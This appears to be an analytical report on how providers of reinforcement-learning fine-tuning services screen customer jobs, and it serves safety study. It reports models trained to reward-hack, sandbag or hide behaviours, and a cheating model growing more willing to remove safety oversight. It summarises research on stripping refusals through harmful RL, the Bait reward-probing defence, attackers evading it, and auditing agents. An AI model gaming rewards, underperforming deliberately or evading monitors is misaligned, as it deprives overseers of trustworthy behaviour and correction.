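This removes most of the restrictions that OpenAI placed on graders. A researcher can score rollouts with human judges, a specialised deception detector or any other program. The researcher can also assign different advantages to different parts of an answer, for example to reward one decision in a long piece of reasoning. Tinker's standard training objective can be replaced with a new one too.

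Tinker does not retrain all of a model's weights. It uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves each large table of weights, W, unchanged and adds a correction made from two much thinner tables:

W′ = W + BA

The shorter dimension of B and A, called the rank, is 32 by default. A table with 4,096 rows and columns holds about 16.8 million numbers, while B and A together hold about 262,000, or 1.6% as many. Thinking Machines Lab has found that LoRA performs roughly as well as full training for RL, so researchers probably lose little performance by using it.

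### What the provider can see

The company's machines generate the rollouts and receive the advantages, so the company could see which answers the training makes more likely, but it cannot see the rule the customer used to score them. In the admission-and-bluff example, Tinker would receive an advantage of +1 for each of the two admissions and −1 for each of the two bluffs. If the admissions were also shorter, a customer who rewarded honesty and one who rewarded brevity would send the same advantages. More rollouts would probably separate these two explanations, but the company would still be guessing the rule from examples.

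The division of work was the same a year after launch. A diagram in Thinking Machines Lab's *One Year of Tinker* (2026) places "code, loss, and rewards" on the customer's side of the connection.

In explaining its release policy, Thinking Machines argues that a hosted training service keeps most of the benefits of openness while letting the provider monitor usage, maintain guardrails and revoke access. The provider loses these controls over a model once a customer downloads its weights, which Tinker allows for the open models customers train.

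Tinker's terms let customers download the weights of certain open models, but not those of the company's own models unless it expressly agrees. The company could therefore offer a closed model through the same three commands. Researchers could still choose the reward function, but they could not download the weights.

### From a waitlist to open access

Tinker launched on 1 October 2025 with a waitlist, and the company approved users gradually. BGR suggested in *Tinker Is Thinking Machines Lab's First AI Product* that this vetting could help keep people from using Tinker to create "nefarious AI models". Early users included the AI safety organization Redwood Research and groups at Princeton, Stanford and Berkeley.

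Slashdot's *Mira Murati's Stealth AI Lab Launches Its First Product* excerpts WIRED's launch report, in which chief executive Murati said that Tinker would make frontier capabilities much more accessible. Her co-founder John Schulman told WIRED that automated systems would later guard against misuse.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Tinker* announced on 12 December 2025 that everybody could use the service, ending a waitlist of a little over ten weeks. On the same day the company added Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight reasoning model with a trillion weights, then the largest on offer. The weights are public, but few people own the hardware to train a model of that size, so Tinker lets customers do training they could not easily do on their own.

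Thinking Machines Lab's *Service Terms of Use* (2026), last updated in January, gives the company the right "(but not the obligation)" to monitor customers by automated or manual review. The company can suspend a customer immediately for breaking its use policy or creating a security risk. The policy prohibits uses that promote violence or harm, and anything else the company considers harmful or objectionable.

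These terms let the company do a good deal of screening but do not commit it to any. They describe no test of training data, reward functions or finished models, and nothing comparable to OpenAI's 13 safety categories. Schulman's automated systems may exist, but customers and outsiders cannot tell what they check for.

The company also promises not to use customers' data or their models' answers to improve its own technology. It may still review this material for safety, but the promise could make it harder to train a misuse detector on real jobs.

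### The use policy for Inkling

In July 2026 the company added its own model, Inkling, to Tinker. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reported that customers could download the model's full weights or fine-tune it on Tinker straight away. Inkling has 975 billion weights and uses about 41 billion of them at a time, according to The Indian Express' *What is Thinking Machines’ first AI model ‘Inkling’*. The article also says that organisations could be responsible for the safety of the versions they train.

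Thinking Machines Lab's *Model Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) applies both to people who download Inkling and to those who train it on Tinker, and overrides Tinker's general terms if the two conflict. It is much more specific than those terms, and its prohibitions include helping anyone make weapons capable of causing mass casualties, attack critical infrastructure or create malicious code.

One clause is especially awkward for safety researchers because its scope is unclear. It prohibits attempts to "circumvent, disable, or remove" the model's safety measures, and then refers to the purpose of engaging in conduct the policy forbids, which may or may not limit the whole prohibition. If it does, a researcher may remove Inkling's refusals for a study as long as nobody then uses the model for something forbidden. Otherwise, training a helpful-only version of Inkling breaks the policy whatever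 the reason.

The policy has no general exemption for research, only a narrow one for sexually explicit material with a scientific or educational purpose. It lets the company agree to different conditions in writing, so a careful researcher would ask first. For somebody who has downloaded Inkling, the policy is only a legal restriction. On Tinker, the company could also enforce it by monitoring what customers train.

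### Credits for safety research

The company wants some of the research that its policy seems to restrict. In August 2026, Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* offered up to $50,000 in Tinker credits for projects on open-weight models. The topics include when narrow harmful training leads to broad misbehaviour, whether early signs can predict severe reward hacking, how to build safeguards that survive "adversarial fine-tuning", and the greatest danger a model could pose after release. Researchers can hardly study the last two without trying to remove a model's refusals.

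Researchers apply for the credits by submitting a proposal, which the company can reject for any reason. Under Thinking Machines Lab's *Safety Research Grant Program Terms & Conditions* (2026), they may use the credits only for that proposal, and unspent credits expire after twelve months. The company therefore knows in advance what a grant holder's training is for, which it doesn't know for an ordinary customer. But Tinker's usual terms still apply, and the grant terms don't explicitly exempt researchers from the ban on removing Inkling's safeguards. An approved proposal might count as written permission, though a researcher would be wise to confirm that with the company.

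Two other conditions could affect safety work. Paid government employees can't apply unless they work for an accredited academic institution, which seems to exclude the staff of government AI safety institutes. Grant holders also need written approval from Thinking Machines Lab before publishing work that uses its materials or refers to it, so someone who used the credits to show that Tinker's screening had failed would need the company's permission to publish the result.

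### Harmful training for about $20

In *Bait*, Huang, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) tested whether a Tinker customer could use RL to remove a model's safeguards. The researchers, from the Georgia Institute of Technology and Google DeepMind, trained gpt-oss-20b, the smaller of OpenAI's two gpt-oss models. An automatic judge then rated the trained model's answers to three sets of harmful requests, with higher scores for more harmful answers.

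| Test requests | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| From the same source as the training requests | 5.34 | 53.00 |
| AdvBench | 0.17 | 67.69 |
| HarmBench | 0.25 | 79.20 |

Huang and colleagues estimate that such an attack can cost as little as $20. The largest increases were on the two sets not used in training, so the model had lost its refusals generally, not just for familiar requests. Its written reasoning also changed from how to refuse to how to answer, although the reward function scored only the final answers.

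The paper gives these scores only for gpt-oss-20b. For Inkling-Small, it describes one demonstration, with the model working as a programming agent. The model refused to help attack a known weakness in Linux before harmful training but produced attack code afterwards. The researchers conclude that the training left the model's programming ability intact, but one example can't establish that, and they do not report using the code to break into a running system.

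The experiment is better evidence about Tinker's screening than about the danger of the model. The weights of gpt-oss are public, and when OpenAI itself trained gpt-oss to be harmful, the model did not reach the High level. Qi and colleagues had already removed GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals for even less money with supervised fine-tuning. But the training on Tinker used openly harmful requests, which a simple content filter could have flagged, and Huang and colleagues mention no attempt by the company to stop it. If Tinker had automated checks by then, they apparently let this job through. The researchers deleted the harmful model and planned to inform service providers before publication.

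### How Bait tests a reward function

To protect such a service, Huang and colleagues propose a defence, also called Bait, that tests how a reward function behaves without reading it. The provider sends the customer some answers it already knows are harmful and checks whether the reward function scores them higher than the model's own answers.

The provider first trains a separate model to give harmful answers. During the customer's training, it replaces some rollouts in a group with answers from this second model, which serve as probes. The customer's program scores the whole group without knowing which answers are probes. The provider then calculates the reward divergence, δ:

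δ = mean reward of the probes − mean reward of the model's own replies

If δ is zero or positive, Bait treats the reward function as harmful and reverses the sign of every reward in the group. If δ is negative, it leaves the rewards unchanged.

| Probe rewards | Rewards for the model's own replies | Reward divergence | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 and 9 | 1, 0, 2, 1 | 8.5 − 1 = 7.5 | Reverse the rewards |
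| 0 and 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 | Keep the rewards |

In the first case, the customer's program gives the probes clearly higher scores. Without Bait, the reply that scored 2 would get an advantage of about +1.4 and the reply that scored 0 about −1.4. Reversing the rewards swaps these values. If the reply that scored 0 was a refusal, the training now strengthens refusals, which the customer was trying to weaken.

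The probes themselves play no part in the weight update. The model didn't write them, and including them would distort the calculation.

#### When an ordinary task looks harmful

Bait often gives false alarms early in ordinary training. If a model can't yet do a task, its own replies and the probes may all score 0, which makes δ 0 and causes Bait to flag the group. The team found that Bait initially flagged up to 75% of groups whose rewards were not harmful, though the rate fell as the model improved.

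Most of these alarms are harmless. If all the model's replies in a group score 0, reversing the rewards changes nothing, and the model would have learned nothing from that group anyway.

A false alarm could matter more if the probe model is better than the customer's model at the customer's task. Suppose the probe model's two replies score 1 and 0, and the customer's model scores 1, 0, 0 and 0. The reward divergence is then +0.25, so Bait reverses the rewards, and the one successful reply gets an advantage of about −1.7. Training would discourage the answer the customer wanted. Huang and colleagues did not see an overall loss of this kind, but they tested only three ordinary tasks. A provider would need to check for it on difficult tasks, where successes are rare and each one affects training more.

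### How well the defence worked

The team could not test Bait on Tinker because customers can't change how the service produces rollouts or updates weights. It built its own training system instead and gave each model an ordinary task alongside the harmful training. The three tasks were an arithmetic card game, chores in a simulated house, and shopping on a simulated website. Accuracy measures how well the model learned the ordinary task.

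| Ordinary task | Harmful score without Bait | With Bait | Accuracy without Bait | With Bait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card game | 28.6 | 6.8 | 91.9 | 95.7 |
| Household chores | 59.4 | 14.5 | 50.1 | 49.1 |
| Shopping | 61.1 | 22.0 | 62.0 | 61.1 |
| Average | 49.7 | 14.5 | 68.0 | 68.6 |

On average, Bait removed about 70% of the harmful score and had almost no effect on the ordinary task. In the card game, it kept the harmful score near 6.75, its level before training. Protection was less consistent on the other two tasks. The harmful score for shopping was 22.0 ± 14.0 over three runs, so at least one run probably produced a model much more harmful than the average.

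Bait also worked when the harmful training used requests from sources the provider had not used to build its probe model. The average harmful score in those tests was below 7. In another test, an attacker who knew how Bait worked escaped detection more often but did not make the model substantially more harmful.

The models were small, with between 1.5 and 8 billion weights. In the card game, the harmful training had less effect on the larger ones even without any defence:

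| Model size | Harmful score without Bait | With Bait |
|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 37.1 | 9.5 |
| 4 billion | 13.9 | 8.4 |
| 8 billion | 11.2 | 7.0 |

Huang and colleagues suggest that larger models may resist harmful RL better. Their own result on Tinker casts doubt on this, because gpt-oss-20b lost most of its refusals despite being larger than any of these models. The two experiments also differed in other ways, including how much of the training was harmful, so they don't establish whether larger models resist better. They also don't show how well Bait would protect a frontier model.

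Huang's experiments with Bait used the same automatic judge to reward answers during the harmful training and to measure the harm afterwards. A model might have learned to satisfy that judge without becoming equally harmful by other standards, so the scores without Bait could be somewhat inflated. Feng and colleagues tried to avoid this problem in their study of TokenBuncher.

Bait would place a moderate burden on a provider. It increased computing time by 3.8% and memory use by 46.7%, mostly because a second model runs alongside the first. The provider must also create, store and secure a model that answers harmful requests freely.

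### Which services could use it

Bait would suit a service like Microsoft's endpoint grader. Microsoft can't inspect the reward function, but it could include bait among the answers it sends out for scoring.

Testing the reward function would have been easier for OpenAI, because it held every grader itself. It could have scored a set of probes before training began, without mixing them into the customer's rollouts, and compared their scores with those of ordinary answers. OpenAI could have used this test, which takes little compute, to check a complicated model grader whose instructions did not show what it would reward in practice.

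The test would be harder to run on Tinker. Tinker receives advantages instead of rewards, but that alone would not prevent the test, because subtracting the group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation leaves the sign of δ unchanged. The larger obstacle is that the customer's program assembles each training step, whereas Huang and colleagues assume that the provider controls the rollouts and the weight update from start to finish. To use Bait in its published form, Thinking Machines Lab would have to run more of the training itself and give customers less of the control that makes Tinker attractive to researchers.

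### A loose mathematical guarantee

Huang and colleagues also prove a limit on how often Bait can miss a harmful reward function. Let C be the highest possible reward, with 0 the lowest, and let β be the average reward divergence that the harmful function produces. Let n be the number of probes or the number of the model's own replies, whichever is smaller. Then:

chance of a miss ≤ 2 × exp(−nβ² / 2C²)

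By default the team used 6 probes in each group of 24, so n is 6. β can't be greater than C, and if the two are equal, the formula gives a chance of a miss of 2 × exp(−3), or about 10%. But β can equal C only if every probe gets the highest reward and all the model's own replies get 0. Bait would then always catch the harmful reward function, so the true chance of a miss would be zero.

The limit becomes weaker as the divergence falls:

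| Average divergence, as a share of the highest reward | Limit on missed detections |
|---|---|
| 100% | 10% |
| 70% | 46% |
| 50% | 94% |
| Below 48% | No useful limit |

In the team's data, most probes scored between 6 and 10, and most of the model's own replies scored between 0 and 2. If the averages were 8 and 1 on a ten-point scale, the divergence would be 70% of the maximum, and the proof would show only that the miss rate is at most 46%. The divergence also shrinks once the model starts writing harmful answers itself, so the guarantee is weakest when an attack has begun to succeed.

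Using more probes would tighten the limit. With 12 probes in a group of 24, the best case falls from 10% to about 0.5%, but the model would have only 12 of its own replies to learn from instead of 18.

The experiments are better evidence than the proof. Against an attacker who did not adapt to the defence, Bait missed fewer than 10% of the harmful groups throughout training. That is a good result for small models, but it was measured under particular conditions, and the proof does not guarantee it.

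### What Bait would do to safety research

Huang and colleagues did not test Bait on research projects, so its effects on them can only be inferred. Those effects depend on whether the researcher's reward function would give higher scores to openly harmful answers.

Bait should leave the rewards unchanged for a researcher who is strengthening a model's refusals, because the reward function would score the probes low and refusals high, making δ negative. Bait can therefore distinguish this project from an attack that uses the same prompts, which a filter on the training data cannot do.

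However, Bait would reverse the rewards for a researcher who wants a helpful-only model, because the researcher's reward function would favour compliance with harmful requests and so score the probes well. The same would happen in a study of how refusals break down during RL, or in a worst-case test like OpenAI's on gpt-oss. Bait can't distinguish a researcher from an attacker, because their reward functions would give the probes much the same scores.

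If the provider applied Bait without telling its customers, the reversal could also mislead the researcher. The model would keep refusing despite being rewarded for compliance, and the researcher might report that it naturally resists harmful RL. The probes would also contaminate the rollouts. With 6 probes in a group of 24, a quarter of the answers the researcher received would come from another model. Someone studying when misbehaviour first appears might find it in the first step, before the model had learned anything.

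Experiments on cheating would often pass the screening. For example, a researcher might reward code that passes a flawed set of tests, to see whether the model learns to exploit the flaw. An openly harmful probe would usually fail the tests and score 0. If the model's own replies score 1, 0, 1 and 0, the reward divergence is −0.5, as in the second example above, and Bait keeps the rewards even if both successful replies cheated. OpenAI's experiment on cheating in programming tasks could probably have been run on such a service.

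It is harder to predict whether Wang and colleagues' experiment with wrong answers would trigger Bait. A reward for inaccurate advice on car maintenance would trigger it if the probe model also gave bad advice about cars, but not if the model answered ordinary questions correctly. A provider could build further probes that bluff, cheat or give subtly wrong answers, which would catch more reward functions that produce misaligned models, including those that researchers wrote for that purpose.

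Bait also offers little protection against customers who want to make a model more capable. A reward for correct answers in chemistry or computer security does not favour a harmful answer over a harmless one if both are equally correct. Bait would probably allow that training, even though the training might give an attacker new skills.

A provider could reduce the damage to research by using the reward divergence as an alarm, without ever reversing the rewards. If δ stayed positive over many groups, the provider could pause the job and ask the customer for an explanation before deciding whether to continue. A researcher could explain the experiment and perhaps get an exemption. An attacker would learn that the provider had noticed the training, but would not yet have a finished model.

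## Auditing a trained model before it is released to the customer

A provider can use bait to test the reward function during training, and can also investigate the finished model before the customer can use it. OpenAI's 13-category evaluation did the latter with fixed tests, which a model can pass if it misbehaves only in situations the tests don't cover. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) proposes giving the work to an AI agent, a language model that uses tools and chooses what to examine next.

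Earlier agents of this kind looked for flaws that researchers had hidden in test models. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* points out that a human auditor can't repeat such a test after learning the answer, whereas many copies of an agent can each start without knowing it. A provider has a harder problem, because most of its customers' models contain nothing to find and each false alarm affects a real customer.

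### How the agent investigates a job

The agent receives the training data, the original model and the trained model. It can read individual training examples, and a smaller language model summarises the whole dataset. It can ask both models the same question and compare their answers, and it can write and run Python programs. It can also run a standard test of 330 harmful requests, unchanged or adapted to something it noticed in the training data.

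Adapting the test can greatly change the measured rate of harmful answers. In one audit, the trained model gave harmful answers to 10% of the requests in the ordinary test and 84% in the adapted one. The original model gave harmful answers to 0% of the requests in the adapted test, so the training had caused this behavior.

After about 20 turns, the agent writes a report and gives the model a risk score from 0 to 10. A score of 0 to 2 means the model behaved appropriately throughout. A score of 5 or 6 means it gave some worrying answers in particular contexts, and 9 or 10 means severe failures in several areas. The provider chooses the score at which to raise an alarm.

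Egler and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4 as the agent, with general instructions and no special training. Claude Opus 4, a larger model, was unsuitable because its safeguards made it refuse to work with some of the dangerous material.

### What the agent caught

The team trained eight harmful and five benign models through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. The harmful jobs used training that simpler filters tend to miss, and all eight got past the service's existing defences. OpenAI's moderation filter flagged nothing in most of the harmful datasets, but it flagged 10.75% of the examples in the ordinary public dataset behind one of the benign jobs.

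For each set of tools, the agent audited every model 20 times, which gave 160 audits of harmful models and 100 of benign ones. The study includes more than 1,400 audits. The table shows how many audits of harmful models raised an alarm at a given false-alarm rate.

| Tools | Detected at 1% false alarms | At 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Standard test only | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| Training data only | 23.1% | 43.1% |
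| Training data and questions to both models | 20.3% | 40.4% |
| The same, with the adapted test | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| The same, with dataset summaries | 4.2% | 59.5% |
| All tools, including Python | 56.2% | 60.1% |

In the best result, the agent caught the problem in 90 of the 160 audits of harmful jobs (56.2%). It caught every harmful job at least once, but some much less often than others.

The results in the 1% column are fragile because they depend on a single false alarm in 100 audits. With all the tools, a threshold strict enough to avoid that alarm would have cut detection from 56.2% to 6.2%. Without Python, detection was 4.2% at the 1% level, although it was almost the same with or without Python at 5%. A few high scores for benign models probably explain more of the gap at 1% than the lack of Python does.

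Combining several audits may make the result more stable. The team had another agent read ten audits of the same model, investigate further and give a final score. When it could only inspect the training data and question both models, this agent detected 49.4% of the harmful jobs with no false alarms, compared with 5.6% for a single audit with the same tools. A single audit of this kind cost about $1, while the average training job cost $120. Ten audits and a final review would cost more than $10 per job, which is still affordable.

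Some false alarms were reasonable. The agent reported that one benign model, trained on harmless protein data, answered questions about biological weapons that the original model had refused, and gave it 6 out of 10. Egler and colleagues count a high score for this model as an error because the training was harmless, but a provider would want to know about the problem before release.

### Ten attackers among 10,000 customers

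Suppose a provider trains 10,000 models, each for a different customer, and ten of the customers are malicious. At the study's best rates, the results would be:

malicious jobs caught = 10 × 0.562 ≈ 5.6

malicious jobs missed = 10 − 5.6 ≈ 4.4

innocent customers flagged = 9,990 × 0.01 ≈ 100

The agent would flag about 106 of 10,000 jobs, and only one in 19 of those would be malicious. The flags would still be useful for deciding which jobs people should review, since they would catch more than half of the malicious ones. But a provider that banned every flagged customer would ban about 18 innocent customers for each attacker.

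Five benign jobs are too few to establish the false-alarm rate across thousands of different customers. At the 5% setting, the agent would catch six attackers and flag about 500 innocent customers, so only one flag in 84 would be correct. Some kinds of customers would probably also be flagged more often than others. In the study, the protein model received some of the higher scores among the benign models, so customers working in biology might face more reviews than those training a model to sort invoices.

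The detection rate could be lower in practice too. The harmful jobs were versions of published attacks, and real attackers could adapt to the agent. The team tried to distract the agent and failed, but they think a skilled attacker might succeed.

### The same audit applied to safety researchers

The calculation changes if the customers are vetted safety researchers. Suppose they submit 10,000 jobs, of which 4,000 deliberately train misbehaviour for honest research and ten are still malicious. A real programme would be much smaller and vetting should keep out some attackers, but the same totals make the two groups easier to compare. The table assumes that the agent detects these model organisms as often as it detected the harmful models in the study.

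| | Ordinary customers | Safety researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious jobs flagged | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| Honest model organisms flagged | 0 | 2,248 |
| Other innocent jobs flagged | 100 | 60 |
| Share of flags that are malicious | 5.3% | 0.24% |

In each group, 0.1% of jobs are malicious. Among flagged jobs, the share is 5.3% for ordinary customers but only 0.24% for the researchers.

A better agent wouldn't solve this. Even one that caught every misbehaving model and never flagged a harmless one would flag 4,010 of the researchers' jobs, and only 0.25% of those would be malicious. The agent is instructed to check whether the model refuses harmful requests, whether its harmful answers are convincing and how widely the problem spreads. These checks don't show why the customer trained the model, so a researcher and an attacker who trained identical models should get the same score.

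The study's own models illustrate the problem. One harmful job used the insecure-code data that Betley and colleagues created for safety research. A perfect agent would have flagged all eight harmful models, even though Egler and colleagues trained them only to test a defence.

Research on auditing requires many models deliberately trained to misbehave. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) list 682 models that they trained to have known habits, many of them harmful, such as playing down fire risks. They used open-weight models, so no provider had to approve the results. On a closed service with a strict auditor, they might have had to argue for hundreds of exemptions.

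The agent's report could still help a provider check a researcher's description of their project. If the researcher has permission to study bluffing but the report describes a model that helps with weapons, the provider has good reason to ask questions. The report is less useful when the approved project is to train a helpful-only model, because the provider would already expect, from the researcher's plan, the behaviour that an attacker would want.

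### Applying the method to RL

All 13 jobs used supervised fine-tuning, so the study provides no detection rate for RL. The agent relied heavily on the example answers to work out what to test, and an RL job has no such examples.

The rollouts and their scores could replace much of this evidence. An agent could compare the highest- and lowest-scoring answers to the same prompt, then check how the answers changed during training. This might be more informative than example answers because it would show what the model actually did.

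Small jobs would produce a manageable amount of material to audit. The study's summary tool read 100 training examples at a time, so it could cover the roughly 10,000 rollouts from OpenAI's sample job in about 100 batches. A run with 9.2 million rollouts would require 92,000 batches, so the agent would probably have to review only a subset.

If the provider also had the reward code, the agent could read it and run it on answers the agent wrote itself, much as Huang and colleagues test a reward function with harmful answers. On a service like Tinker, the agent would have only the rollouts and advantages.

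In August 2025, Microsoft previewed a feature that automatically evaluates an RL job at each checkpoint. The feature is meant to help customers follow their training, but an auditing agent could also use the results.

Side effects would be harder to find because they may appear only outside the training tasks. OpenAI's cheating model became more willing to remove safety oversight, which an agent reading only its programming rollouts might not discover. The agent in the study could ask only single questions, so it would probably have missed the misbehaviour that Anthropic's models still showed in longer tasks. Egler and colleagues suggest adding conversations with several turns. False alarms might also become more common, because an innocent customer's model can learn to cheat on a badly designed reward function.

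### Newer tools and what providers use

Some newer tools don't need the training data, which makes them promising for RL. Shenoy and colleagues train a small set of extra weights, called an introspection adapter, that makes a fine-tuned model describe what it has learned. They tested it on nine models that had learned to answer harmful requests while appearing normal in ordinary use. The adapter identified this behaviour 57.8% of the time on average, and at least once in seven of the nine models.

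That figure isn't comparable with Egler's 56.2% because Shenoy's team counted a success if any of five guesses described the behaviour, whereas Egler's agent had to separate harmful jobs from innocent ones. The adapter can also give false reports. It reported deliberate underperformance on tests in 33.0% of answers from models that had this habit and 15.8% of answers from comparable models that didn't.

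The adapter also had mixed success with a model trained to exploit a scoring system's biases. This behavior resembles reward hacking, although the model did not learn it through RL. The adapter revealed 16 of the model's 52 habits, compared with two without it, but never the underlying aim of getting high scores. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) later tested eight versions of a smaller model and found that the adapter's success ranged from zero to 100%.

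Other methods compare the trained model with the original. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) compares the two models' next-word probabilities, but the auditor needs a list of tasks that includes the affected one. *Watch the Weights* looks for new behaviour in the differences between the two models' weights. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* does this too, and adds a method that uses the models' outputs. A closed model's provider has everything these comparisons require, even when the customer keeps the reward function private.

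It is uncertain how well any of these tools would work on RL-trained models. *AuditBench* (2026), a collection of 56 models built with hidden behaviours to test such tools, found that results on models trained one way often failed to carry over to models trained another way. It also warns that narrow, deliberately planted behaviours may be easier to find than problems that emerge gradually.

No provider appears to have said publicly that it runs an auditing agent on customers' jobs. Tinker's terms don't mention one, although Schulman, who co-wrote the study, works at the company that runs Tinker. Microsoft has the nearest documented practice. It simulates a conversation with the trained model and checks the answers for violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm. It tells the customer which categories the model failed, but stores only a verdict of "deployable" or "not deployable". An auditing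 agent's report would give a researcher more specific evidence to respond to.

Egler and colleagues released their code, so other providers can try the method. They say it needs more work before a provider could rely on it, because attackers would still often escape detection.

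## Vetted access for researchers: proposals and existing programmes

A provider can't distinguish a researcher from an attacker by auditing the trained model, so it also has to know who the customer is and what the training is for. Researchers have been proposing special access for vetted outsiders for several years, and AI companies have tried several versions, some of which included fine-tuning. But no large developer appears to have announced a standing programme that lets outside safety researchers run RL on its strongest closed model with their own reward functions.

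### A research API, proposed in 2023

A customer's program uses a model through an application programming interface (API). In October 2023 Bucknall and Trager proposed that providers build "research APIs", which would let outside researchers do more with a model than ordinary customers can.

They sorted access into five groups: drawing answers from a model, fine-tuning it, inspecting its internal workings, modifying those workings, and getting background material such as training data. They divided fine-tuning into supervised training, training with a custom loss function (the formula that training tries to minimise) and RL. They thought some alignment projects couldn't be done without RL.

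Bucknall and Trager then looked at how researchers had accessed the models studied in 66 safety papers. Nineteen of the papers were about alignment, and almost three-quarters of those involved fine-tuning. Of the 19, eleven used models built by the researchers' own organisations, eight used open models, and none used an API. The sample favours industry, because they started from the publications of five AI organisations and added papers that cited them. But the results are consistent with the complaint that outsiders could do little of this work on closed models.

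Seven of the 12 researchers interviewed, all of them academics, said that access often decided which projects they took on. One wanted to compare supervised fine-tuning with RL from human feedback on OpenAI's models but dropped the idea because "you cannot do RLHF fine-tuning through the API". Another, who was studying how fine-tuning changes model behaviour, could not have done the project without fine-tuning access. Secrecy about the fine-tuning method was also a problem. One team suspected that OpenAI's service trained only a small part of the model, so it trained its comparison model the same way.

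Only one interviewee in the published excerpts asked specifically for RL, so the interviews are weak evidence of demand for it. Bucknall and Trager accordingly recommended that providers offer supervised fine-tuning at a minimum, and more flexible methods to trusted researchers who could show that they needed them. They also asked providers to explain their training methods and keep old models available.

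To limit misuse, Bucknall and Trager suggested several tiers of access, with the most sensitive open only to people who had earned more trust and perhaps signed confidentiality agreements. Researchers would get the minimum access their project required and might have to show that their computer security was good enough. A board independent of the company's research staff could decide each application, or a separate organisation could act as an intermediary between companies and researchers. Bucknall and Trager acknowledged that someone would still have to decide what counts as research and who belongs in which tier.

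### Three access levels for evaluators

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sets out tiers of access in more detail. It covers outside evaluators who test a model for dangerous abilities, usually before its release. An evaluator has a narrower task than a researcher pursuing their own question, but the company faces much the same risks in giving either of them access.

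| Level | Access to the model | Fine-tuning | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Answers and written reasoning, including from a helpful-only version; filters can be switched off | None | Basic | At least 20 business days |
| AL2 | Also token probabilities, sampling settings and the responses of safety filters | On the evaluator's own data, unfiltered | More about internal tests and how the model will run | At least 20 business days |
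| AL3 | Also the model's internal activity and full access to the filters | With the evaluator's own loss function | Detailed, including the make-up of the training data | More than 20 business days |

Even the lowest level includes access to a helpful-only model, which customers of OpenAI's RL service never had. The time allowance is also generous by recent standards, since outside evaluators had only a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

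This scheme has no separate category for RL. Reward access resembles the custom loss function in AL3, since both let an outsider choose the training objective. But OpenAI's service let customers write graders without seeing the model's internal activity, so a company could offer reward access without the rest of AL3.

Charnock and colleagues see fine-tuning as especially valuable to evaluators when customers can also fine-tune the model, and they cite a recommendation to this effect from the AI Evaluator Forum. By the same reasoning, a company that sells reward access should let its evaluators use RL.

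The first risk they name is misuse by the evaluators themselves, since an evaluator planning a cyberattack could ask a helpful-only model for help. Fine-tuning results also show which methods get past a company's safeguards, so a leak would help attackers. Evaluators who work for several companies might carry technical secrets from one to another. Access also takes up staff time, because company employees have to set up the safeguards and supervise the evaluators.

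The proposed remedies are mostly ordinary ones from other industries:

- Technical: the weights stay on the company's servers, accounts expire automatically, and a log records who did what.
- Legal: both sides sign nondisclosure agreements and agree on rules for the evaluation.
- Organisational: the company screens visitors, gives each person only the access their role needs, divides sensitive duties among several people, and appoints one employee to coordinate the work.

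Charnock and colleagues think these measures put AL2 "clearly within reach" of frontier companies. This is their judgement, since they did not test the safeguards against anyone determined to get round them. Their claim is more plausible for supervised fine-tuning, which companies have already opened to selected outsiders, than for AL3, which nobody appears to have tried on a closed model.

### What the EU Code of Practice requires

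European law gives evaluators some support. In July 2025, independent experts appointed by the European Commission completed the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which sets out how developers can meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. The Code is voluntary, as its lead drafters note in a statement republished by the Future of Life Institute.

Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to give evaluation teams "adequate access" to the model. According to a passage quoted in the discussion of *Model access for third parties*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, this includes, where appropriate, the version with the fewest safeguards, such as a helpful-only model. The company must weigh the security risks of this access and take suitable precautions. Most evaluations should get at least 20 business days.

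Signatories must also appoint independent outside evaluators. According to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a company is exempt if its model is "similarly safe" to one that has already been through the process, or if it can't find a qualified evaluator.

It is less clear whether evaluators may train the model. Charnock and colleagues think evaluators may need to fine-tune it when testing how well its safeguards resist attack. They treat a custom loss function as something a company may offer voluntarily, and admit that the Code leaves room for disagreement about which access is appropriate.

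These provisions cover assessments of the serious risks of particular models. They don't give safety researchers a general right to use a closed model for their own experiments. A university group studying how deception develops during RL could rely on them only if the company accepted the project as such an assessment.

### What companies have granted

Early access went to a handful of people. Stein-Perlman (2024), in *AI labs can boost external safety research*, reported that OpenAI had let some academics fine-tune GPT-4 in 2023, including Jacob Steinhardt and Daniel Kang, and had shown the model to a few safety researchers before its release. Anthropic had given fine-tuning or other deep access to one outside researcher, and Google DeepMind had given no one such access to its frontier models. According to *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*, DeepMind kept the safety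 training in place and did not allow fine-tuning when outside groups tested Gemini 1.0 Ultra and Gemini 1.5 Pro for dangerous abilities.

The exemption from safety filters that OpenAI gave Dubiński and colleagues was another individual arrangement.

In December 2024, OpenAI's *Early access for safety testing* invited safety and security researchers to apply by 10 January 2025 to test its next frontier models before release. Applicants could propose new tests of a model's abilities, or controlled demonstrations of serious harm that a reasoning model could cause. The announcement does not mention training, so the programme was no help to researchers who needed to modify a model. It also does not describe how OpenAI would monitor participants.

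In 2026 companies began to relax safeguards for some users. A commenter on *Model access for third parties* mentions OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber and Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, to which outside organisations can apply if safeguards interfere with their security work. The commenter knew of no equivalent for research on AI itself. As described there, both programmes affect which requests a finished model will fulfil, and neither includes training.

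Anthropic released its Mythos 5 model through Project Glasswing, an arrangement for protecting important software, in collaboration with the US government. To qualify, an organisation had to maintain code that would be catastrophic to lose. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of the partners could affect more than 100 million people. This criterion is sensible for choosing who gets help with defence, but it doesn't test whether someone is a careful researcher. One participant in the discussion observed that a safety organisation with the best security in the world would not have been admitted.

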